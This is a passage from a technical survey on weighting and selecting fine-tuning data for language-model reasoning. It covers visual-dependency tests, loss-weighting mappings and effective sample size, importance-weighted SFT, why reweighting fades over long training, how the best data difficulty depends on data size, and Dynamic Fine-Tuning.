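Gan and colleagues also checked whether their model used the images. They tested the models on 500 questions from each benchmark, using the right image, a blank image and an image from another question. The model trained on ViCoR's selection lost 48.9 points of accuracy with blank images and 30.7 with mismatched ones. The largest losses among the other models were 34.4 and 21.6 points. The ViCoR-trained model was also the most accurate with the right images, so its larger losses reflect heavier use of the image rather than a weaker model.

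The blank-image result probably overstates the difference. If the model's accuracy on these questions was near its usual 65%, it fell to about 17% with a blank image, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Some of its answers may have been refusals or otherwise unusable. A mismatched image is a fairer test because the input still looks normal.

Another test hid part of the image in 362 questions that every model had answered correctly. Hiding the region that annotators had marked as the evidence lowered the ViCoR model's accuracy by 26.3 points, while hiding an equally large patch elsewhere lowered it by 16.9. For the other models, the difference between the two drops was not distinguishable from zero. Together with the mismatched-image results, this is evidence that the ViCoR model relies less on text shortcuts, although the method's other ingredients may have contributed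 to this along with the score.

Asking a model whether the image matters takes less compute, since it needs one generated judgement per problem. *MathVis-Fine* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had a judge model score the visual dependency of about 5,400 maths problems with their images, and people checked a sample. A problem scores 1 if essential information appears only in the image, 0.5 if the image clarifies a problem that could in principle be solved from the text, and 0 if the image is redundant. These scores describe what a problem logically requires, because the method doesn't test problems without their images or examine how the trained model behaves. The model can therefore still guess the answer to a geometry question from its wording even if the question scores 1.

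The label also does a different job from an SFT weight, because its main use is in reinforcement learning, where it scales part of the reward:

$$\text{reward} = r_{\text{answer}} + 0.9 \times \lambda \times \frac{r_{\text{index}} + r_{\text{content}}}{2}$$

Here λ is the visual dependency, r_answer is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, r_index measures whether the model referred to the right parts of the image, and r_content measures whether it described them correctly. A correct answer with perfect use of the image receives a reward of 1.9 when λ is 1, 1.45 when λ is 0.5, and 1 when λ is 0. The training method compares four attempts at the same problem and divides by the spread of their rewards. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, any nonzero λ cancels, so 0.5 and 1 have the same effect.

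During the SFT stage, which comes first, any λ above zero switches on an additional loss, but λ does not scale the ordinary loss on the target text. The additional loss trains the model to pick out the right image regions and compares its output with and without them. Xu and colleagues want the output to change when those regions are removed, but their published formula adds the size of that change to a loss that training minimises. This would discourage the change, so the sign may be a misprint.

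The full method scored 77.3% on the maths part of MathVista, a benchmark of visual problems, compared with 73.7% for MINT-CoT, an earlier model it builds on. When Xu and colleagues gave every problem the full visual reward regardless of its label, accuracy was 74.7%, so adjusting the reward to the problem accounts for much of the gain. They also sampled 100 problems at each level and measured the correlation between the visual reward and whether the final answer was right. It was about 0.05 where the judge had labelled the image redundant and above 0.65 where it had labelled the image essential, which suggests that the labels reflect a real difference between the problems. On a separate benchmark, the model's rate of describing visual details that weren't there fell from 38.5 to 34.8. Xu and colleagues didn't report ablated-input accuracy, the accuracy when the image is withheld, so it is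 unclear how often the model still answers from the text alone.

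## Turning scores into training weights

In the simplest weighting scheme, each example i has a weight wᵢ that multiplies its SFT loss Lᵢ, and training minimises the average over all N examples:

$$L_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i L_i$$

An example with weight 2 pulls on the model's parameters twice as hard as it would in ordinary SFT, and an example with weight 0 doesn't pull at all. A developer who wants to weight examples by the removal gap (how much the reasoning trace raises the log-probability of the answer) would go through these steps:

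1. Score every example with a chosen model.
2. Map each score to a weight, for example exp(gap/1.5).
3. Divide the weights by their mean, so that they average one.
4. Cap the largest weights.
5. Treat each weight as a constant when computing the gradient.
6. Train for some number of steps.
7. Rescore the examples with the updated model and return to step 2, or keep the original weights to the end.

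Step 3 keeps the comparison with unweighted SFT fair. If the weights averaged 2.4, plain gradient descent would make updates 2.4 times as large, and any difference in results might come from this higher effective learning rate. Step 3 matters less with Adam, the optimiser most developers use for fine-tuning, because Adam already rescales its updates by the recent size of the gradient.

Step 5 matters when the weight depends on the model being trained. The gradient of w × L is then w∇L + L∇w, and the second term trains the model to make the weight smaller. With removal-gap weights, the model can do that by getting better at guessing the answer without the trace, which the weights are supposed to discourage. Treating the weight as a constant removes the second term.

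### Mapping, capping and effective sample size

Suppose eight of ten examples have a gap of 0.2 and two have a gap of 3.0. The mapping exp(gap/1.5) gives weights of 1.14 and 7.39. The two high-gap examples then account for 14.8 of the total weight of 23.9, so their share rises from 20% to about 62%.

Concentrating the weight in this way makes training noisier. The usual measure is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would carry as much information as the weighted set:

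$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{23.9^2}{8 \times 1.14^2 + 2 \times 7.39^2} \approx 4.8$$

The ten weighted examples therefore give a gradient about as noisy as the average of five ordinary ones, assuming each example's gradient is equally noisy. The divisor 1.5 sets the tradeoff between emphasizing the two examples and limiting this noise. Doubling it to 3 gives the two examples a 39% share and an effective sample size of 8.2, while halving it to 0.75 gives them a 91% share and an effective sample size of 2.4.

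After division by the mean, the weights are 0.48 and 3.09. A cap of 2 can then work in two ways.

| Weights | Each low-gap example | Each high-gap example | Share of the two | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 20% | 10 |
| Exponential, mean one | 0.48 | 3.09 | 62% | 4.8 |
| Capped at 2 | 0.48 | 2 | 51% | 6.2 |
| Capped at 2, the rest raised until the mean is one | 0.75 | 2 | 40% | 8 |

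Capping the weights lowers their mean to 0.78. Rescaling all ten to restore a mean of one would raise the high-gap examples to 2.56, above the cap, so the last row raises only the other eight. "A cap of 2" could describe either row, but the share of training that goes to the high-gap examples differs by 11 percentage points between them.

The exponential is one of several possible mappings, and the next table applies four to the same ten examples. The last column shows how much more weight an example with a gap of 8 would get than one with a gap of 3. This matters because a gap of 8 is less likely to come from unusually valuable reasoning than from a trace that gives away an answer the model would never have guessed, or from a wrong label that the trace supports.

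| Mapping | Formula | Share of the two | Effective sample size | Gap 8 relative to gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | exp(G/1.5) | 62% | 4.8 | 28 |
| Softmax over a batch of B | B × exp(Gᵢ/1.5) / Σⱼ exp(Gⱼ/1.5) | 62% | 4.8 | 28 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + exp(1.5 − G)) | 49% | 6.6 | 1.2 |
| Threshold | 1 if G > 1.5, otherwise 0 | 100% | 2 | 1 |

The exponential needs a cap because it has no upper limit. The sigmoid levels off by itself, but the developer has to choose its midpoint. If most gaps fall on one side of it, the weights will be nearly equal.

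A softmax takes exponentials and normalises them within each batch, so an example's weight depends on the other examples in its batch. A gap of 3.0 gets a weight of 3.09 in the batch above, 4.18 if the other nine examples all have gaps of 0.2, and exactly 1 if all ten have gaps of 3.0. In a batch of one, the weight is always 1, so the scores have no effect. This can happen by accident when a developer splits a large batch into single examples to save memory and normalises each one separately. The weights in the published LIFT loss cancel for the same reason.

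Thresholds turn weighting into data selection, which *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) describes as the hard version of reweighting. The model then learns nothing from the examples that score below the threshold. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) reports a test loss of 0.578 on unseen science and maths data after weighting a full pool of examples, against 0.619 for the best method that kept only the top-scoring ones. This result doesn't isolate the effect of soft weights, because the two methods also compute their scores differently. The weights came from an optimisation against a small set of high-quality target data.

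### Averaging over tokens or over examples

In the weighted loss above, Lᵢ is the mean loss over the tokens of example i, so a weight of 3 gives a short trace the same influence as a long one. Many training programs instead average the loss over all tokens in the batch, which makes an example's influence proportional to its weight times its length.

The averaging rule can matter more than the score, because traces vary in length by a factor of ten or more. Suppose a batch holds a 50-token solution with weight 3 and a 1,000-token solution with weight 0.5. If the program averages over examples, the short solution gets 3/3.5 of the total weight, or 86%, as the developer intended. If it averages over tokens, each token carries its solution's weight, so the short solution gets 150/650, or 23%.

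One way to account for token averaging is to normalise weights by token share, as *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) does for whole domains of pretraining text. Its method makes each domain's weight inversely proportional to the square root of the domain's recent loss, then rescales the weights to average one across the tokens that count towards the loss. This keeps the overall scale of the loss steady, but a long example still counts for more than a short one with the same weight.

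With either form of averaging, an example's weight applies equally to all its tokens, so a weight of 3 triples each token's contribution to the loss. Because the trace usually has far more tokens than the answer, the weight mostly trains the model to write similar traces.

### Multiplying the loss or sampling more often

A developer can also leave the loss unchanged and draw examples in proportion to their weights, which has the same effect on average. In ten draws from the ten examples, each high-gap example comes up about three times. But each low-gap example has a 61% chance of never being drawn, whereas loss weighting includes every example in every pass.

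The two methods also differ in step size. Loss weighting takes one large step based on the model's current error. Sampling takes three ordinary steps at different times, and the error has usually shrunk by the second and third, so their combined effect is smaller. Many fine-tuning runs also clip gradients, scaling down any gradient above a set length. With small batches, clipping can undo much of the effect of a large weight, but it has little effect on repeated sampling.

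### Cancelling the shortcut's pull

Weights can stop a shortcut from forming at all in the logistic example, where a cue agrees with the label in 90 examples and disagrees in 10. Without weights, the initial pull is 40 units on the shortcut and 10 on the reasoning feature. If each exception has a weight of 9, the pulls become:

- on the shortcut, 90 × 0.5 − 9 × 10 × 0.5 = 0 units;
- on reasoning, (90 + 9 × 10) × 0.5 × 0.2 = 18 units.

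Dividing by the mean weight of 1.8 brings the pull on reasoning back to 10 units and leaves the pull on the shortcut at zero. The shortcut's pull stays at zero from then on, because a model that ignores the cue has the same error on all 100 examples, so the pulls from the two groups keep cancelling. The weighting reduces the effective sample size from 100 to 36.

The pull of the shortcut cancels only if the weight is 9. With a weight of 3, the shortcut still has a pull of 30 units. With a weight of 20, the pull is −55, and the model starts by learning to do the opposite of what the cue suggests. A developer who knew the cue could count the exceptions and set the weight exactly, but scores are meant for cases where the developer doesn't know the cue.

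The removal gap comes fairly close if the scoring model already follows the cue. In the earlier "altogether" problems, such a model produced gaps of 0.02 for ordinary problems and 3.0 for exceptions. With the mapping exp(gap/1.5), an exception weighs about 7 times as much as an ordinary problem, and the initial pull is about 10 units on the shortcut and 16 on reasoning. If the scoring model has not learned the cue, the gaps are equal and the pull on the shortcut stays at 40 units.

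### Importance weights in the statistical sense

Statisticians use the term "importance weight" in a more specific sense. If the training examples come from a distribution p and the developer cares about a different distribution q, weighting each example by q(x)/p(x) makes the weighted average an unbiased estimate of the average under q. The two distributions determine this ratio, so the developer has no mapping or divisor to choose, but knowing the distributions is difficult.

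The weight of 9 is a ratio of this kind. The cue is right 90% of the time in the training data. If it were right half the time in the target distribution, ordinary examples would get a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and exceptions would get 0.5/0.1 = 5, which is nine times as large. Weights such as exp(gap/1.5) are heuristic. Like any positive weights, they imply some target distribution, but nobody chose it, and there is no theorem that a model trained for it will reason better.

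Two recent methods apply probability ratios to SFT. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) starts from the RL objective, the average reward of the model's own responses. Suppose a reference model π_ref wrote the training responses and a filter kept the good ones, so the reward R is 1 for a kept response and 0 for a discarded one. For a response τ, the average reward under the trained model p is the average of p(τ)/π_ref(τ) × R over the reference model's responses. Because a probability ratio x is never smaller than 1 + log x, the average of R × log p(τ), plus a constant, is a lower bound on the average reward. Maximising this bound is the same as ordinary SFT on the kept responses. The bound gets looser as p moves away from π_ref.

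Importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT) tightens the bound by weighting each response by q(τ)/π_ref(τ), where q is a slightly older copy of the model in training. Qin and Springenberg illustrate it with a choice between two levers. The left lever gives a reward half the time, the right lever always does, and the reference model picks at random. The kept data contain two right pulls for every left one, so SFT learns to pull right two-thirds of the time and gets 5/6 of the maximum reward. iw-SFT then gives each right pull twice the weight of a left one, which raises the ratio in the weighted data to four to one. If the model fits the data fully between updates, the ratio rises to eight to one in the next round, and the model ends up always pulling right.

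The same feedback can reinforce shortcuts. The ratio is high for responses to which the current model assigns more probability than the reference model did, whether or not the answer needed reasoning. If the model has started to answer from a cue, examples where the cue works would get more weight. Qin and Springenberg point out that the weights can grow without limit or make training ignore much of the data, and they clip or smooth the weights to prevent this.

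They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 curated reasoning traces. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, was 66.7% with iw-SFT and 56.7% with plain SFT on the same data, a difference of three problems. On GPQA Diamond the figures were 64.1% and 60.6%, and on the maths set MATH-500 they were 94.8% and 94.4%. The researchers didn't have access to the model that wrote the traces, so they used the starting model as π_ref. The ratio in this experiment therefore measures how far the model has moved since training began, rather than how it compares with the source of the data.

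Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, use ratios for a different purpose, to prepare a model for the RL stage that usually follows SFT. Their method, PEAR, weights each token by how plausible the rest of the trace is to the model in training:

$$G_t = \gamma^{\,T-t} \prod_{j=t+1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_\beta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}$$

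Here π_θ is the model in training, π_β is the model that wrote the trace, y_{<j} is the tokens before position j, and γ is a discount slightly below one. Suppose a token is followed by two others, to which π_β gave probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 and π_θ gives 0.3 and 0.4. Ignoring the discount, that token's weight is (0.3/0.9) × (0.4/0.8), or about 0.17. The rationale for this low weight is that during RL the model learns from its own attempts, which will rarely continue the way this trace does, so a step that leads there is of little use.

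Multiplying ratios over thousands of tokens can produce extremely large or small weights, so PEAR limits each token's log-ratio to between −0.08 and 0.3 and the logarithm of the final weight to between −10 and 5. Even so, a weight can reach 148, and about 125 consecutive tokens at the lower limit can reduce the weight of every earlier token to the minimum of 0.00005. Zhang and colleagues also tried using one weight for the whole trace and one weight per block of tokens, and both versions also beat standard SFT. They treat all weights as constants when computing the gradient.

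After one epoch of SFT and an identical RL stage, PEAR raised average accuracy over five maths benchmarks from 39% to 43% for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 35% to 41% for the 8B model. Weighting each token by its own ratio alone did worse than plain SFT in three of four models. Zhang and colleagues note that PEAR may not beat plain SFT before the RL stage, so a developer who stops after SFT has no reason to expect a gain. They also tried replacing π_β with other models from the same family, and the best substitute matched the original on logic puzzles. The method therefore seems to work without an exact probability ratio.

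Both methods tend to favour responses to which the model already assigns high probability, while loss-based weights favour those to which it assigns low probability. Neither group of researchers measured shortcut use.

### Why weights can fade in large models

Weights influence what a model learns early in training, but the influence can disappear with enough training. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained image classifiers on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. In the first epochs, the models predicted the class with the larger weight more often. After 1,000 epochs, the share of predictions for each class no longer depended on the weights, and models trained with different weights mostly agreed on individual images. The same happened when they fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise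 paraphrases, and when they gave 5% of the training images wrong labels.

With the logistic loss, weighting an example can lose most of its effect as training continues. Let the margin m be the amount by which the model's internal sum favours the correct label. Once m is large, the loss is about e^(−m), and a weight of 9 turns it into 9e^(−m), which equals e^(−(m − 2.2)). The weight therefore has the same effect on the loss as reducing the margin by 2.2. That is a large change when typical margins are around 2. But a model that already classifies everything correctly can keep lowering its loss by increasing all its margins, and when they reach 50, a difference of 2.2 hardly affects where the boundary between the classes lies. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of this effect and extends it to weights that the model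 learns during training.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove a broader result that covers weights that change during training, including methods that keep raising the weight of whatever has the highest loss. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training. The argument is short for a linear model with squared error. Every update adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters, and the weights change only the proportions. If the model has more parameters than examples and the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one combination fits all the examples perfectly, so any run that reaches zero error must end at that combination, whatever weights it used.

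The researchers extend the result to very wide neural networks. They assume that every example's weight settles at a value above zero. This excludes thresholds, which set some weights to zero so that the model no longer has to fit those examples. Byrd and Lipton saw the same distinction in practice. Removing part of one class from the training set changed the final model's predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate did not change them back. Drawing some examples more often would have the same problem as weighting, because copies of an example add nothing new to fit.

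Researchers have proposed several ways to preserve the effect:

- **Early stopping** ends training while the weights still matter. Zhai and colleagues accept that it helps on some easy tasks, but cite two large comparisons on more realistic data in which reweighting methods still did not significantly beat ordinary training.
- **Regularisation** with an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, stops the margins from growing without limit. Byrd and Lipton found that it restores some of the effect, whereas dropout, which randomly switches off units, does not. Zhai and colleagues prove that the penalty must be strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data noticeably.
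- **Changed losses** keep the weights relevant at any margin. If the loss falls as 1/m instead of e^(−m), an example with weight 9 needs nine times the margin to reach the same loss, however long training lasts. Another option, logit adjustment, builds larger margins for small groups directly into the loss.

These results apply only partly to SFT, which usually lasts one to three epochs. In the first epoch, the model trains on each example once, so the weight scales the only step that example contributes. The BERT models with the most extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle, while Byrd and Lipton note that developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. In the logistic example, the shortcut also gains its lead early in training, so the weights act when they are most useful. For runs that stop early, *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes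 theory in which the benefit depends on how the weights change the margins and how well they balance the training data against the target distribution.

The number of epochs is only a rough guide to when weights stop mattering, because a weight has little effect once the error it multiplies is close to zero. An example with weight 9 and an error of 0.01 affects training less than an unweighted example with an error of 0.1. A model with billions of parameters may fit a few thousand examples in far fewer passes than BERT needed, and some reasoning studies train for eight or ten epochs. Weights may also lose their effect on some tokens sooner than on others. When a trace states the result, the answer tokens that follow become easy to predict very early in training, while the wording of the trace stays uncertain for much longer. A weight could therefore keep shaping how the model writes after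 it has stopped affecting the answers. None of these experiments tested a large language model, so developers would need to track the loss on their high-weight examples, measuring answers and traces separately.

### Fixed or updated weights

Fixed weights take little compute and are easy to reproduce, but they are based on scores from a model that may not have learned the cue yet. One solution is to fine-tune briefly, score the examples with the resulting model, and start again from the base model with weights based on those scores. Another is to rescore during training, so that exceptions to the cue gain weight as the model comes to rely on it.

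Recomputing the removal gap during training takes little extra compute. The ordinary training step already gives the probability of the answer given the trace, so the only extra work is a pass over the question and answer without the trace, which is usually a much shorter sequence. LIFT's scores take far too long to calculate to be updated during training.

Updating the weights during training can also shift them towards bad data. Suppose the weights follow exp(loss/1.5) and one of ten examples has a wrong label. Its loss stays at 3 while the loss on each of the other nine falls from 1 to 0.1. The mislabelled example's share of the total weight then rises from 30% to 43%, because it is the only example the model fails to learn. With fixed weights, its share would have stayed at 30%. The removal gap is less prone to this problem if the trace contradicts the wrong label, because the gap is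 then low or negative.

In *Rethinking Data Curation in LLM Training*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the broadest case for updating example weights during training. Their method, ADAPT, keeps every example and adjusts its weight, which they describe as giving each example its own learning rate. The weight depends on how similar the model's internal representation of the example is to its representations of a small validation set. The weights change as the representations change, and they report that the emphasis moves from coarse patterns to finer distinctions in meaning. In both instruction tuning and pretraining, ADAPT did better across benchmarks than earlier online methods and methods that select or mix the data beforehand, with the same amount of compute.

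ADAPT differs from selection in two ways, because it keeps all the data and updates the weights on the examples, so comparing the two methods doesn't isolate the effect of either change. Testing fixed weights computed from the same similarity score would separate the effects. The score in *Rethinking Data Curation in LLM Training* also measures resemblance to a validation set, not a need for reasoning. If the shortcut cue works in the validation set too, nothing in the method would favour the examples where it fails.

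The same condition applies to other methods that update weights using trusted data. *DataFlex* (2026), which presents a software framework for this kind of training, traces them to earlier work that weighted each example by whether its gradient agreed with the gradient on a held-out set. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) applies the idea to language models in two stages. It first discards examples whose gradients look unhelpful, then chooses non-negative weights so that the combined update from the rest matches a target gradient. Based on ablations, the paper attributes most of the gain to separating the two stages, because gradients from single examples are too noisy to set precise weights until the worst examples are removed.

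## Choosing between harder and easier examples

Many weighting schemes favour harder examples, and some evidence supports this. *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (2026) selects difficult and varied traces using a model's loss on their opening tokens, much as Jin and colleagues do. It reports gains of up to 1.7% over other selection methods on medical and maths benchmarks. But other researchers have got much larger gains by favouring text to which the model already assigns high probability. Differences in the amount of data, the strength of the base model and the length of training explain much of the disagreement.

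### Difficulty and the amount of data

In *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) sorted three datasets by the length of their reference traces and split each into thirds. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each third separately, then tested the models trained on maths data on MATH-500 and those trained on science data on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The table gives accuracy in percent.

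| Training data | Easy third | Medium third | Hard third |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Math | 61.1 | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| OpenMath | 71.7 | 70.1 | 69.0 |
| OpenScience | 53.4 | 53.0 | 41.2 |

The best third of the examples differs by dataset, and it is never the hardest third. Trace length is an imperfect measure of difficulty, but on OpenMath, a 72-billion-parameter model failed more often on problems with longer traces.

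Liu and colleagues found that the effect of filtering traces by length depended heavily on the amount of data. Removing the longest 10% of traces from samples of OpenR1-Math raised accuracy when the samples were small but lowered it when they were large. Removing the shortest 10% made little difference with small samples and raised accuracy with large ones.

They then ran a much larger experiment on OpenMath. They sorted its problems into seven bands by trace length, from under 1,000 tokens to between 16,000 and 20,000. From each band they drew training sets of 1,000 to 128,000 examples, doubling the size each time, and fine-tuned the 1.5B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Math for one epoch on each set. They scored each fine-tuned model by its average gain over the base model on three maths benchmarks.

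For any given number of examples, the gain rose with difficulty up to some middle band and then fell. The best band moved towards harder problems as the number of examples grew, because gains from the easy bands levelled off sooner. The 7B model gained from a wider range of bands than the 1.5B model. The pattern also appeared with Llama-3.2-3B, with science questions, and with other difficulty scores. When the researchers sorted problems by the 72B model's failure rate, the best band moved from under 25% with little data to between 25% and 50% with more. When they sorted problems by the base model's loss, it moved from 0.6–0.8 to 1.2–1.4.

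The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of data size from the effects of text volume and training length. A trace in the hardest band has at least 16 times as many tokens as one in the easiest, so equal numbers of examples give very unequal amounts of text. With one epoch and batches of 64, training on 1,000 examples takes about 16 updates and training on 128,000 takes 2,000, so some of the effect may come from longer training. Data size also can't explain the results in the table above. The OpenMath thirds hold about 67,000 examples each and the OpenR1-Math thirds about 31,000, yet easier data worked better in the larger set. The table ranks difficulty within each dataset, so one dataset's easy third may be as hard as another's middle third.

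### Why the best difficulty moves

To find out what causes the pattern, Liu and colleagues used iGSM, a program that generates grade-school word problems with a chosen number of arithmetic operations. They first taught Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B the format by training it on 2,000 problems for each operation count from 2 to 8. They then fine-tuned it on problems of a single difficulty, such as 6, 10 or 14 operations, and tested it on 50 problems at each count from 2 to 20.

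Training on easy problems improved accuracy on easy tests and lowered it on hard ones. Training on a small set of very hard problems lowered accuracy at every difficulty level, including levels the model had already learned. The training loss had converged in every run, so the model had fitted the hard examples without learning a method that worked on similar problems. With more data, training on harder problems began to improve accuracy on the harder tests, while more easy data helped little.

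Liu and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between two gaps. The generalisation gap is the loss of performance on new problems of the same kind as the training problems, and the extrapolation gap is the further loss on problems of a different kind. They adapt a standard result from learning theory, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$\text{test loss} \le \text{training loss} + C\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{train}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{pre}}) + \ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \frac{5}{2}\ln n + 8}{2n-1}} + C \cdot \mathrm{TV}(D_{\text{test}}, D_{\text{train}})$$

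Here n is the number of examples and C is the largest possible loss. The KL term measures how far the fine-tuned parameters are from the pretrained ones, with each treated as a probability distribution. TV, the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, runs from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they don't overlap.

The square root corresponds to the generalisation gap and shrinks as n grows, roughly halving when n quadruples. The last term corresponds to the extrapolation gap and doesn't depend on n. If harder examples require a larger move from the base model but resemble the test problems more closely, easier examples are better when data is scarce, because the size of the move matters most then. As n grows, the size of the move matters less and the best difficulty rises. A stronger base model also raises the best difficulty, because it needs a smaller move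 to fit the same examples.

Neither supposition is part of the proof. Liu and colleagues note that the bound does not itself imply that harder data increases the KL term, and they call their use of it interpretive. The other supposition fails in their arithmetic experiment. Each operation count from 2 to 20 makes up one nineteenth of the test set, so the total variation distance between the training and test distributions is 18/19 whether the model trains on 6 operations or 14. The bound therefore can't explain why harder training transfers better to hard tests, and the evidence for the tradeoff comes from the measured accuracies.

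### Likely and unlikely answers to the same question

Longer training can favour harder data even when the amount of data stays the same. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, collected answers to 12,000 maths questions from two teacher models. They built two training sets covering the same questions, one with the answer to each question that the student model found most probable and the other with the answer it found least probable. The table shows their results, averaged over ten benchmarks.

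| Student | Likely answers, 1 epoch | Unlikely answers, 1 epoch | Likely answers, 5 epochs | Unlikely answers, 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 21.8 | 13.3 | 23.4 | 15.6 |
| 3B | 29.7 | 18.7 | 32.1 | 25.5 |
| 4B | 44.1 | 35.0 | 47.8 | 45.3 |
| 7B | 45.9 | 38.3 | 47.5 | 48.5 |
| 8B | 68.6 | 64.7 | 69.6 | 71.1 |

Training on likely answers worked better for every student after one epoch. After five epochs, unlikely answers were slightly better for the two largest students. In an example from the paper, the smallest student trained on unlikely answers repeats the question and then gets stuck on a wrong number, while the 7B student finishes the solution. Dang and colleagues relate their result to a 2022 finding by Sorscher and colleagues that easy examples are worth keeping when data are scarce and hard ones when data are plentiful.

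The reversal is small, and each score is from the best of up to 20 checkpoints, chosen on the benchmark itself. The students also differ in more than size. The 7B model is a maths specialist, and the 4B and 8B models belong to a newer generation. One of the two teachers was a Qwen model, like all the students in the table, so the likely answers may have come mostly from that teacher. If so, part of the difference comes from the teachers' styles and not from how hard the reasoning is.

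### Giving likely tokens more weight

Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) favours what the model already finds likely at the level of single tokens. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, derive it by rewriting SFT as a form of RL. For each response y that the model samples to a prompt x, policy-gradient RL moves the parameters along r∇log π(y|x), where r is the reward and π is the probability the model gives the response. SFT doesn't sample anything, but its update towards a reference answer y* can take the same form:

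$$\nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi(y \mid x)}\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

The two sides are equal because the model would write y* with probability π(y*|x), which cancels the denominator. Read as RL, the right-hand side gives a reward of 1 for reproducing the reference answer exactly and 0 for anything else, then multiplies it by 1/π. Wu and colleagues argue that this last factor harms generalisation, because it is largest for the answers that the model finds least likely. Multiplying the loss by π removes it. The probability of a whole response is usually too small to work with, so they multiply each token's loss by that token's own probability pₜ:

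$$L_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_{t} \mathrm{sg}(p_t) \log p_t$$

The symbol sg means that the weight is treated as a constant when computing the gradient. The weight changes the pull on the correct token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, from 1 − p under SFT to p(1 − p) under DFT. For a token with probability 0.9, the pull is 0.1 under SFT and 0.09 under DFT. For a token with probability 0.01, it is 0.99 under SFT and 0.0099 under DFT. The pull is therefore about ten times as strong for the unlikely token as for the likely one under SFT, but about a ninth as strong under DFT.

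The derivation is a weak argument against SFT. The factor 1/π only makes up for how rarely the model would sample the reference answer, and SFT's gradient on the correct logit never exceeds 1 in magnitude. The derivation also concerns whole responses, and weighting whole responses by their probability didn't work. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.8% on five maths benchmarks after this training, compared with 15.9% before it. Weighting individual tokens instead raised the average to 31.6%.

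The experimental results are much stronger. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 maths problems and got these averages over the same benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |

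DFT also did better than SFT on most code and visual reasoning benchmarks. But on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6% and DFT lowered it to 30.1%. A fact the model doesn't know consists of unlikely tokens, which DFT mostly ignores. Wu and colleagues say that, for the same reason, DFT may also be a poor choice for hard examples.

### Where favouring likely tokens stops working

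Whether DFT helps depends on how familiar the base model is with the material. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT with an objective that maximises each target token's probability, which has the same gradient as DFT. The paper estimated familiarity by the average probability the base model gives the target tokens. The table shows average accuracy for maths and medicine, and exact matches for the puzzles, which use words drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters.

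| Task | Base model | Average token probability | SFT | Maximising probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | about 0.5 | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Letter puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 35.2 | 0.0 |

On the puzzles, DFT initially gives nearly every target token a gradient about a hundredth as large as under SFT, so the model barely starts to learn. In maths, Li and colleagues got 38.2% with ordinary SFT that skipped every token with a probability below 0.2, which suggests DFT helps in maths mainly by suppressing the least likely tokens. Li and colleagues warn that average probability is only a proxy for ability, since a model can be confidently wrong.

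Some of DFT's advantage also comes from how researchers sample answers. Wu and colleagues tested their models at a temperature of 1, at which a model often picks tokens other than the most likely one. DFT makes a model nearly deterministic, so it is less likely to pick a bad token. *InfoSFT* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with models that always choose the most likely token. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B then scored 61.6% on MATH-500 after SFT and 59.2% after DFT, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 24.0% and 15.5%. Only Qwen2.5-Math-7B still did better with DFT, at 65.4% against 53.4%. With eight sampled attempts per problem, all three models solved more problems after SFT than after DFT, because DFT had removed much of the variety in their answers.

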